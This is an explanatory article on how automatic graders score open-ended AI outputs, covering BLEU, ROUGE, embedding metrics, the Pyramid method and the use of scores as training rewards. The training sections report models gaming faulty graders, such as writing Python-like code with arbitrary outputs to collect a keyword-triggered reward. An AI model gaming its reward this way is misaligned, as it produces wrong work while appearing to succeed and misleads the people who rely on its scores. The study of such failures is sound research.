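# Grading open-ended AI outputs when many different answers are correct

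## The problem of grading when many answers are correct

Grading an AI system's output means giving it a score, usually by some automatic method. This is simple when a question has one right answer, because the output can be compared with that answer. But much of what people ask of a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request, called the prompt) has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) classified 26,070 user queries as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. A summary, a bug fix or a story can be good in many ways, and a good one may look nothing like the answer the person who designed the grading had in mind.

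In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. A language model then labeled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but models also compared time to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%), a weaver (13.6%), a fire, a currency, a train, a glacier and a candle. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers made several comparisons.

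A competent reader would probably accept most of these, along with plenty that no model wrote. The *acceptable set* for a prompt is all the answers that a competent, informed person would count as good. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. Let V be the space of all candidate answers, and let S\* be the subset that is correct for the task. Any grading method accepts some region Ŝ of V, and it makes errors where Ŝ and S\* differ. Anyone can write out S\* in full when the task is to find the words with a double letter in a list of fifteen, but nobody can when the task is to write a metaphor about time.

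### Where the many answers come from

Good answers can differ only in wording. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, yet a program that compares characters may treat them as different.

Correct answers can also differ in content. One fair summary of an article about a factory closure might lead with the lost jobs, and another with the owner's debts. The same is true of answers to short factual requests. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe", to which "Lisbon, Oslo, Prague" and "Rome, Vienna, Dublin" are both full answers with no words in common. The paper calls such answers "alternative-correct", which distinguishes them from rewordings.

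Correct answers can differ in method and still reach the same result. To find how many divisors 196 has, one person factors it into 2² × 7² and computes (2+1)(2+1) = 9, while another lists 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196 and counts them. This is common in code. To count the distinct items in a list, one programmer sorts the list and compares neighbors, another keeps a record of the items already seen, and both programs return the same number.

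Correct answers to a request for a story, riddle or gift suggestion differ in invention or taste, and they share no result that a grader could check.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting two answers as different if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By that standard, changing only the character names doesn't make a story different. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the standard depends on the task: solution strategy matters in a math problem, plot or setting matters in a story, and answers to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" shouldn't differ at all. In that paper's small study of 105 pairs of answers, annotators' labels of "same" or "different" matched 99% of the time for questions with a single factual answer and 74% of the time for creative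 writing. People can therefore disagree about whether two stories are different even before they judge which is better.

### Graders and their errors

A *grader* is a function that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) writes this as r = V(x, y). Many graders also take an expected answer as input. The score may be pass or fail (1 or 0) or a number on a scale. An ideal pass-or-fail grader would return 1 for every output in the acceptable set and 0 for everything else.

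The graders used in practice fall into a few types. *Reference-based scoring* compares the output with one or more *reference answers* written or chosen in advance. Its simplest forms count shared words or measure closeness of meaning, so a good answer that resembles no reference scores low.

*Software tests* run the code a model has written and check what it does, so the wording of the code doesn't matter. But a test can require a detail that wasn't stated in the task.

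An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to grade another model's output. It may be given a reference answer or a *rubric*, which is a list of separate criteria. It can recognize a paraphrase that word counts miss, but the reference or rubric still favors the answers its author thought of.

A *reference-free judge* is an LLM judge that receives only the prompt and the output. It has no expected answer to compare the output with, so the grade depends on what the judge model happens to favor.

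A *preference model* learns from people's choices between answers and gives any answer a single score. The score predicts what people like those in the data would pick, which is not quite the same as whether an answer is acceptable.

Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists much the same strengths and weaknesses. It recommends using human graders, who are slow and expensive, mainly to calibrate the automatic ones.

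In every family, a grader can make a *false rejection*, giving a low mark to an acceptable answer. Exact matching is especially prone to this because it passes an answer only if it repeats the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared exact matching with human verdicts and found that it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Paraphrases caused some of the false rejections, and partly wrong references or incomplete lists caused others.

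The opposite error is *false acceptance*, when a grader passes an incorrect answer. Loosening a grader tends to reduce wrongful rejections but increase false acceptances. In the same comparison, replacing exact matching with a check for containment reduced the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19, but 2 of the 26 wrong answers passed. Software tests also accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public code benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

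False acceptances are much easier to find than false rejections, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry in an answer key but not a missing good one. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of mistake, models caught the wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as the omissions. The same researchers had models write software tests for programming tasks. The tests passed only 19–42% of the correct programs, largely because the models had added requirements that were not in the tasks. Yet these models judged single programs fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74–0.90 (F1 combines both kinds of error into one number, and 1 is perfect), which suggests that recognizing a good answer is easier than describing all of them in advance.

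*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, gives neither credit nor penalty to an output that matches nothing in the rubric, since it may be a valid design that the experts never considered. Only an output that contradicts the rubric loses points.

A grader can also err by ranking one answer above another that is equally good. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* rates exact, reworded and alternative correct answers roughly equally, so a grader that consistently prefers one of these kinds is making a mistake. This error is hard to prove because someone must first establish that two different answers are equally good. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) avoids this difficulty by having judges compare an answer with a copy of itself, which should result in a tie.

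How often a judge reports ties depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scoring answers separately left 59.8% of pairs tied, while comparing them directly ("Which is better, A or B?") left 3.9% tied. The additional verdicts were informative in that study, and choices between two answers improved. But a judge that names a winner 96% of the time will usually name one even when comparing two equally good metaphors.

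### Why one score cannot reveal sameness

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model therefore defines a *probability distribution*, p(y | x), over all possible answers y to a prompt x. *Sampling* means drawing an answer at random from this distribution, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

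A setting called temperature controls how evenly the model draws from the possible next words. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes a model at temperature t as drawing each word with probability proportional to p^(1/t), where p is the word's probability at temperature 1. If two words have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first is twice as likely as the second. At temperature 0.5, it is four times as likely.

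A model's distribution of answers can be far narrower than the set of acceptable ones. When a user asks GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10, it may answer "7" more than 60% of the time, compared with 10% in an even spread, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Any single "7" is acceptable, but the model gives it too often. In the extreme case, called *mode collapse*, a model gives nearly the same answer every time although many good ones exist. This can result from the way developers train models.

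A grader that scores answers one at a time cannot detect that a model keeps repeating the same answer. A model's average score on a prompt x is the sum, over all answers y, of p(y | x) × V(x, y). If the score V is 1 for every acceptable answer, a model that spreads its probability over the whole acceptable set and a model that always returns the same acceptable answer both average 1. Drawing more samples does not help, because the grader still scores each one separately.

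Hashimoto and colleagues made this argument about human judges. In their argument, human writers choose evenly from a set S of good sentences, and a judge must decide whether a sentence came from a human or a model. A judge who does not know the model's probabilities can only guess "human" for anything in S. That guess is wrong half the time, whether the model matches the human writers perfectly or can produce only one sentence from S.

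In their experiments, lowering the temperature of a model that wrote news headlines from 1.0 to 0.7 raised its quality score, which came from human ratings, from 0.58 to 0.92. Its variety score fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have been misled into calling the change an improvement.

Standard practice also fails to measure variety. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) notes that human evaluators usually rate texts one at a time or in pairs, so their ratings do not measure variety. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated a single or best answer. To measure variety, a grader has to score several answers together, which gives a *set-level score*.

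### Measuring a model and training it

A grade can be used to compare a model with others or track its progress, which leaves the model unchanged. It can also be used as a *reward* in training, which changes the model. The same code can serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is now retiring, describes graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used method for training a model on a reward. In outline, the model samples several answers to one prompt, and the grader scores each. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

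Suppose a grader scores four metaphors about time 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the 0 wrongly rejects a good line about a glacier. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three accepted metaphors each get an advantage of +0.58 and the glacier line gets −1.73. After enough training steps like this, the model will hardly ever write about glaciers.

When grading is used for measurement, someone can correct the grader's errors afterward. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found several faults, including a grader that penalized "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive set-up around it, the same model scored 95%. Uncorrected errors can distort a comparison if they affect one side more than the other, but the harm is to people who read the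 score.

A model in training adapts to its grader's errors. Egashira and colleagues separate random errors, which occur by chance, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the prompt or answer and which a model can therefore learn to avoid or exploit. They trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. When one grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually caught up with a model trained on accurate grades, so the errors only delayed its learning. The model lost little by dropping the format because the same number can be written in another one. In an open-ended task, a model could stop producing a whole class of acceptable answers.

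Systematic false acceptances did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that true accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the grader passed anything containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training on accurate grades. The model had started writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output.

Not every grading error ruins training, but a false acceptance becomes dangerous when the model can find it and repeat it. Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that the kind of error matters more than its rate. One model still reached 72.02% on a math benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without the flips. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, models trained on code tests with naturally occurring false acceptances kept improving, and the amount of wrong code that earned a reward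 stayed flat.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a question has one right answer, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. Chen and colleagues came a little closer to open-ended work, using answer keys written by a model as the reward. This lowered accuracy by 1.9 points where all the acceptable answers were known and the key missed few of them. It lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on a task of naming words with a given meaning, although the dictionary that supplied the correct answers for that task is itself incomplete.

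Ranking equally good answers seems to be the mildest grading error when scores are used only for measurement. If a judge gives the river metaphor 0.51 and the glacier 0.50, a model's average changes by at most 0.01. In training, however, GRPO subtracts the mean of the two scores (0.505) and divides by their standard deviation (0.005), which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a full pass and a complete failure. Some variants omit the division, which makes the training signal much weaker. The signal still has the same direction at every step, though, and a slight but consistent preference among good answers may be enough to eliminate most of them.

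## Scoring by similarity to reference answers

The oldest automatic graders of open-ended text score an answer by its similarity to one that someone has already written. They come from machine translation, where most sentences can be translated well in several ways and developers wanted a new score after each day's changes to a system. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed judging a translation by how close it is to one or more professional translations of the same text. The score can be fair only to the extent that these references represent the full range of acceptable translations.

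### BLEU

BLEU compares *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. "On the" is a 2-gram, or bigram. For each length n, the method computes a precision:

p_n = (n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

If every matching word counted, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because all seven of its words occur there. BLEU therefore credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

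The next step combines the precisions for n = 1 up to N, usually 4, in a geometric mean. It uses a geometric mean because long runs match much less often than single words, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. But if any precision is zero, the whole score is zero. Many programs avoid this by smoothing, or adding a small amount to counts of zero.

Precision alone would also give full marks to the two-word output "of the" whenever a reference contained that phrase. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty*, BP. If the output has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r, BP is 1 when c > r and e^(1−r/c) otherwise. An output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score. The full formula, with equal weights, is:

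BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The BLEU formula has no term for recall, the share of the reference's words that the output reproduces. Papineni and colleagues left it out on purpose. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", a good translation uses one of the adverbs, and an output with all three would be worse despite its higher recall.

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "a feline was resting on the rug", two of the output's seven words match ("on" and "the"), and so does one of its six bigrams ("on the"). The output is longer than the reference, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty. BLEU-2, which counts only single words and bigrams, is √(2/7 × 1/6), or about 0.22. No trigram matches, so BLEU-4 without smoothing is zero.

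Adding a second reference, "a feline was lying on the rug", raises BLEU-2 to √(6/7 × 4/6), or about 0.76, even though the output has not changed. Six of the output's seven words and four of its six bigrams now match. BLEU-4 is still zero, because every run of four words in the output includes "resting", which neither reference contains.

Papineni and colleagues warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgment. A system that writes "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if all the references have "economy of East Asia". They expected these discrepancies to average out over a large test set, provided that translators with different styles had written the references. In their test, BLEU ranked two human translators and three programs in the same order as human judges did. The scores meant little in themselves, though, because they depended on the number of references.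 One human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), adapted the idea to summaries, where leaving out important content is a common way to fail, and replaced precision with recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the output also contains) / (all n-grams in the reference)

A variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. The full measure combines the two, but the summarization contests of the time counted only recall.

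Here are the scores of three outputs against the single reference "the cat sat on the mat":

| Output | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a feline was resting on the rug | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| the cat sat on the rug | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| the mat sat on the cat | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The absurd sentence, in which the mat sat on the cat, scores highest on two of the three measures, and the feline sentence scores lowest on all three. A pass mark would not help, because any mark low enough to accept the feline sentence would also accept the absurd one.

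With several references, Lin's basic formula adds up the matches and the totals over all of them. If the second reference is again "a feline was lying on the rug" and a model reproduces it word for word, the output matches seven words there and two in the first reference, for a score of 9/13, or 0.69. A perfect copy of an approved answer therefore loses almost a third of the marks because the other approved answer uses different words. Lin considered it reasonable to favor a summary closer to the consensus of the references. The paper also defines a version that takes the best score against any one reference, which would give the copy a 1. But the ROUGE software leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against those that remain, and averages the results. With these two references, the copy scores 1 and 0.33, for an average of 0.67.

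### Comparing meanings

Later metrics tried to give credit for paraphrase. METEOR, which Han (2016) describes in *Machine Translation Evaluation Resources and Methods*, also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms. BERTScore goes further and replaces each word with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, and it is 1 when they point the same way. For a reference with words x_1 … x_m and an output with words y_1 … y_k, the basic version is:

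R = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

P = (1/k) × Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the average similarity between each word in the reference and its closest match in the output. P is the same average, taken over the words in the output and their closest matches in the reference. "Cat" can match "feline" and "mat" can match "rug", so the paraphrase gets partial credit, while BLEU gives it none.

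All of these formulas are fixed in advance. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, distinguish them from machine-learned metrics, which score an output against a reference using parameters trained to match human judgments. In an early design, Guzmán, Joty and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Translation Evaluation with Neural Networks*, gave a neural network a reference and two candidate translations. The network converted the words, syntax and meaning of all three into vectors and then picked the better candidate.

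Embeddings help when two good answers have the same meaning in different words, but much less when good answers differ in content. "Time is a river" and "time is a pickpocket" are both acceptable metaphors, but even a perfect measure of meaning would give them a low similarity score because their meanings differ. Embeddings can also lead to wrong answers being accepted, because words of the same kind tend to have similar embeddings even when the difference matters, as with "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in the date of a meeting.

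### Adding references

Writing more reference answers can cover more of the acceptable set, but acceptable wordings multiply quickly. If a writer can choose among five expressions at each of ten places in a sentence, the sentence has 5^10 versions, or nearly ten million.

Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued in *HyTER* that the existing formulas were sound and only the sets of references were too small. Their annotators built networks of interchangeable phrases by hand. An annotator would list alternatives for "prime minister", such as "premier" and "head of government", then use that list inside "the Italian prime minister" and "the prime minister of Italy", and continue up to the whole sentence. Each path through the finished network is one translation. The annotators built networks for 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. One annotator's network typically held 1.5 million English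 translations of an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million of a Chinese one. Merging all the annotators' networks brought the figures to more than 20 billion.

The HyTER score is the smallest number of word changes that would turn the output into some path in the network, divided by the length of that path. The larger sets brought scores closer to human ratings. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is worst, human translations from Arabic scored 59.9 by BLEU with one reference, 41.5 by BLEU with three and 18.4 by HyTER. Human raters gave the same translations 5.3. HyTER also ranked five translation programs in the same order as people did, and BLEU did not.

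Each annotator needed two hours or more per sentence, and the networks were still incomplete. When Dreyer and Marcu checked translations that other professionals had written independently, the nearest path in the network differed from them by 19% on average for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences were small, such as an optional "the" or a "this" for "that". Billions of references still did not include what another competent translator wrote, even though the source text fixes the meaning of a translation. Stories and metaphors don't have that constraint.

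The choice of references can matter more than their number. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) noted in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original. References written this way favor systems that do the same. The researchers asked linguists to rewrite existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning, then scored 22 systems from a 2019 translation contest against both versions.

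The rewritten references lowered the scores but improved the ranking. Kendall's τ between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, on a scale from −1, when two rankings disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair. Facebook's system, which people had rated best, scored 43.6 (BLEU times 100) with the original reference and ranked sixth among the top seven systems. With the rewritten one, it scored 15.1 and ranked first. BERTScore's τ with human ratings also rose, from 0.78 to 0.82, so comparing embeddings had not removed the influence of the translators' habits.

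The matching phrases help explain the result. After a thorough rewrite of the references, the phrases that still match are mostly names, numbers and other content that any faithful translation has to keep. In the Facebook system's output, the 4-gram that most often matched the original references was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. The top matches with the rewritten references included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", with three each.

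Pooling references added little to this. BLEU reached a τ of 0.75 with two original references, 0.79 with two rewritten ones, and 0.75 with all four. The 0.79 was no better than the best single rewrite. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) tested paraphrases written by a program, which moderately improved BLEU's agreement with people. Paraphrases written by people did best, but their gains were limited too. Rewording a reference also cannot add content that its author didn't think of.

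### When more references make the score worse

Conversational replies differ in content much more than translations do, and using more references to score them can do harm. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) reports on a contest in which systems had to continue Reddit discussions using facts from a linked web page. Each of the 2,208 test items had five replies by real users as references. The organizers also entered a dummy system that always answered "I don't know what you mean."

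With five reference answers, the dummy system scored a BLEU of 2.87%, higher than all 26 submitted systems, which scored between 1.01% and 1.83%. Only human replies scored higher than the dummy. With one reference answer, almost all the submitted systems beat the dummy.

Yoshino and colleagues suspect that the cause is BLEU's reliance on precision. An n-gram gets full credit if it occurs in any one of the references, and among five Reddit replies there is often one that contains "I don't know". The dummy's n-grams then match even if the other four replies are about something else. Extra references raise the score of a specific, informative reply much less, since five strangers are unlikely to have made the same point in the same words.

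Human raters, however, scored the dummy below the best submitted system. On a five-point scale, the dummy got 2.60 for relevance and 2.32 for interest, while the best system got 2.99 and 2.87. Replies drawn at random got 2.35 for interest, about the same as the dummy.

An older variant of BLEU called NIST corrected the error by weighting each n-gram by its information:

Info(w_1 … w_n) = log2( count(w_1 … w_{n−1}) / count(w_1 … w_n) )

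If half of all instances of "I don't" continue with "know", NIST gives "I don't know" a weight of 1. A continuation that occurs one time in 1,024 has a weight of 10. None of the simple baselines, including the dummy, came close to the top systems under NIST, even with five references.

The bias in similarity scoring thus depends on the number of references. An output scores higher against a single reference if it makes the same choices as the reference's author, down to sentence structure, and higher against many references if it uses phrases that appear in all sorts of answers. An answer that none of the reference authors would have written scores badly in both cases.

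### BLEU as a training reward

Despite these faults, BLEU worked surprisingly well as a training reward in *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train modern language models on general requests. Researchers who used BLEU to train translation systems in the 2010s had run into unstable training and degraded output.

The researchers first tested BLEU as a grader on 889 requests for which a user had compared two chatbot answers and chosen one. Other language models wrote the reference answers. BLEU with five references chose the same answer as the user 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a preference model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. When a very small model wrote the references, BLEU's agreement with users was only 60.9%, lower than that of always choosing the longer answer. The researchers had removed every pair that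 users called a tie, so the test left out equally good answers.

They then trained three models with GRPO, using each answer's BLEU score as the reward. They chose the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU, from a pool made up mostly of writing tasks. An LLM judge graded the models' answers on four benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 after training on the preference model's scores and 35.3 after training on random rewards. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

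Part of this success comes from GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group. BLEU can therefore give good answers low scores, as long as the better answers score higher. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. An answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scores 0.18, and one with wrong figures scores 0.10. In a group of only these two answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as an ideal grader would produce.

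The starting model matters too, because a model without instruction training often fails in ways that are obvious from comparison with any reference. Asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. Almost any sensible answer would share more words with the reference. When the researchers trained on 1,000 prompts where the model's BLEU was already high, the average score was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU gave 45.3. The two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with BLEU being useful for telling failures from reasonable attempts and of little use for comparing the reasonable ones.

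Much of the benefit probably came from the references rather than the scoring formula. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers, reached 45.8 on the 7B model when it ran for as many steps as the BLEU training. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 37.7, compared with 33.8 for BLEU. Using more references did not clearly help. Training with five per prompt scored 44.2, while the best single set, about half of it written by people, scored 45.3. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were much longer than the others, gave only 34.6.

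BLEU scores agreed least with users' judgments on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different. BLEU did comparatively well on writing, where a model can learn to write one good story by imitating a reference. On a set of creative tasks, the 7B model trained with BLEU scored 66.7, and the one trained with the preference model scored 67.2.

It is unknown whether the BLEU-trained model can still write different answers to the same prompt. The benchmarks used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so the model produced only one answer per prompt. Self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to compare a model's answers with one another, can measure variety, but Chang and colleagues did not report how much answers to the same prompt varied.

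The formula gives reason to expect a loss. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", and a model in training produces "the cat sat on the rug" and "a feline was resting on the rug". Both are fair paraphrases, but their BLEU-2 scores are 0.82 and 0.22, respectively. In a group of two, training pushes the feline sentence down as much as it does the wrong population figure.

Many of the trained Qwen2.5-3B's answers did begin with the same word, although BLEU had not rewarded this. After BLEU training, the model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which opened almost none of the untrained model's answers and appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. After training on the preference model, it began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified slight tendencies already present in Qwen, since the Llama model rarely used either opening.

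## Summarization: scores against references and the judgments of readers

Two careful people who summarize the same article usually choose different content. A 50-word summary has room for only a few of the facts in a long article, and the choice depends on what the writer thinks readers need.

In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much human summaries of the same text differ. They used three collections in which several people had summarized each text, and scored each person's summary against the others' with ROUGE-L. The averages were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Human summaries thus score low against one another, even though reference-based scoring treats them as the standard of quality.

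### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to account for this variation. Its premise, stated by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown in *The Pyramid Method*, is that summaries with different content can be equally good. People apply the method by hand, comparing facts instead of words.

Several people first summarize the article independently. An annotator then groups the passages in their summaries that express the same fact, however they word it. Each of these facts is a *content unit*, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A few units usually have high weights and many have low ones, which gives the pyramid its shape. Suppose four writers, A to D, summarize an article about a factory closure:

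| Content unit | Writers who included it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The factory will close | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 300 people will lose their jobs | A, B, C | 3 |
| The owner cannot repay its debts | B, D | 2 |
| The union plans a protest | A, C | 2 |
| The factory opened in 1962 | C | 1 |
| The mayor has offered a loan | D | 1 |

To grade a new summary, the annotator adds up the weights of the units it contains and divides by the highest total possible with that number of units. A summary that mentions the closure, the debts and the loan has a total weight of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The highest total for three units is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78. A summary that mentions the closure, the jobs and either the debts or the protest scores 9/9.

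If writer D's summary were the only reference, a simple count of shared facts would reverse this order. The summary with the closure, the debts and the loan would match all three of D's facts, while the one with the closure, the jobs and the protest would match only one.

A summary can still lose points for good content that none of the writers chose. If a new summary reports the closure, the jobs and a rival's offer to buy the site, the offer earns nothing but still counts as a third unit, and the score drops to 7/9. A larger group of writers makes this less likely, but the weights still measure how many writers included a fact, which is only a proxy for its importance.

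### Atomic content units

Most summarization datasets have only one human summary per article, so they can't supply these weights. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, adapted the idea to a single reference. The researchers split each reference into *atomic content units*, or ACUs, which are facts too small to divide usefully. Crowdworkers then checked which of these facts appeared in a system's summary:

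ACU score = (reference units that the summary contains) / (all units in the reference)

A longer summary can contain more units, so the researchers also defined an adjusted score. When a summary of |s| words is longer than its reference of |r| words, they multiply its score by e^((1 − |s|/|r|)/α). They chose α so that the adjusted scores no longer correlated with length. On one dataset of news articles, a system called CTRLSum had the highest plain score, 44.6%, but another called BRIO, whose summaries were slightly shorter, had the highest adjusted score, 37.2%.

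The resulting benchmark, RoSE, contains about 22,000 graded summaries by 28 systems. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The crowdworkers who had rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 5 for an earlier benchmark, SummEval, reached only 0.49.

The higher figure shows that people can agree on whether a summary contains a given fact. It doesn't show that the fact belonged there, because the author of the single reference had already decided which facts to include. All ACUs also count equally, so the protocol lacks the part of the Pyramid method that accounted for differences between writers.

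Both steps can now run without people. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) describes two metrics. In the two-stage metric, a language model fine-tuned on RoSE's human-written units extracts the facts. The one-stage metric skips the extraction.

### When readers and references disagreed

The choice of reference mattered more once large language models could summarize from a plain instruction. Earlier systems learned to imitate a dataset's references because they were trained on its article–summary pairs. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave GPT-3 only a description of the task and compared its summaries with those of models fine-tuned on large summarization datasets. People overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but the fine-tuned models scored higher on ROUGE.

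Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found the same mismatch and traced part of it to the references, which were not written as stand-alone summaries. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompanied articles on the two news sites, and XSum uses the bold opening of BBC articles. The researchers took 100 articles from each dataset, collected summaries from ten large language models and two fine-tuned ones, and had three crowdworkers rate each summary. The table compares the datasets' references with the summaries of Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Faithfulness is the share of ratings that found the summary true to the article, and the other two scales run from 1 to 5.

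| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci on CNN/DailyMail | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci on XSum | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

A summary's similarity to an unfaithful reference is a poor guide to its own faithfulness. On XSum, Kendall's τ between the systems' ROUGE-L scores and their faithfulness ratings was −0.27. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were better, the τ between ROUGE-L scores and relevance ratings was 0.72.

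Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. When these summaries replaced the XSum references, ROUGE-L scores matched the faithfulness ratings much more closely. Crowdworkers rated the freelancers' summaries about as highly as the model's, with scores of 4.26 against 4.40 for relevance and 4.39 against 4.26 for coherence.

The two kinds of summary were nonetheless quite different. Passages that Instruct Davinci copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, while the freelancers' averaged 2.1. Six annotators compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement on individual pairs was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.07. Each annotator leaned consistently toward one style. One of them had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own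 words, yet preferred the model's copied phrases 57% of the time. People may therefore write references in a different style from the one they prefer to read.

Better references therefore solve only part of the problem. Readers' ratings also have a weakness, which Liu and colleagues found by having crowdworkers grade summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles under several conditions. In one, the raters saw the article, in another they saw only the summary, and in a third they judged how similar the summary was to the reference.

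Across 12 fine-tuned systems, ratings given with the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings given without it, at 0.88 with summary length, and at −0.25 with ratings of similarity to the reference. Some agreement between ratings given with and without the article is natural, since readers can judge clarity either way, but they can't tell whether a summary includes the important facts without knowing those facts.

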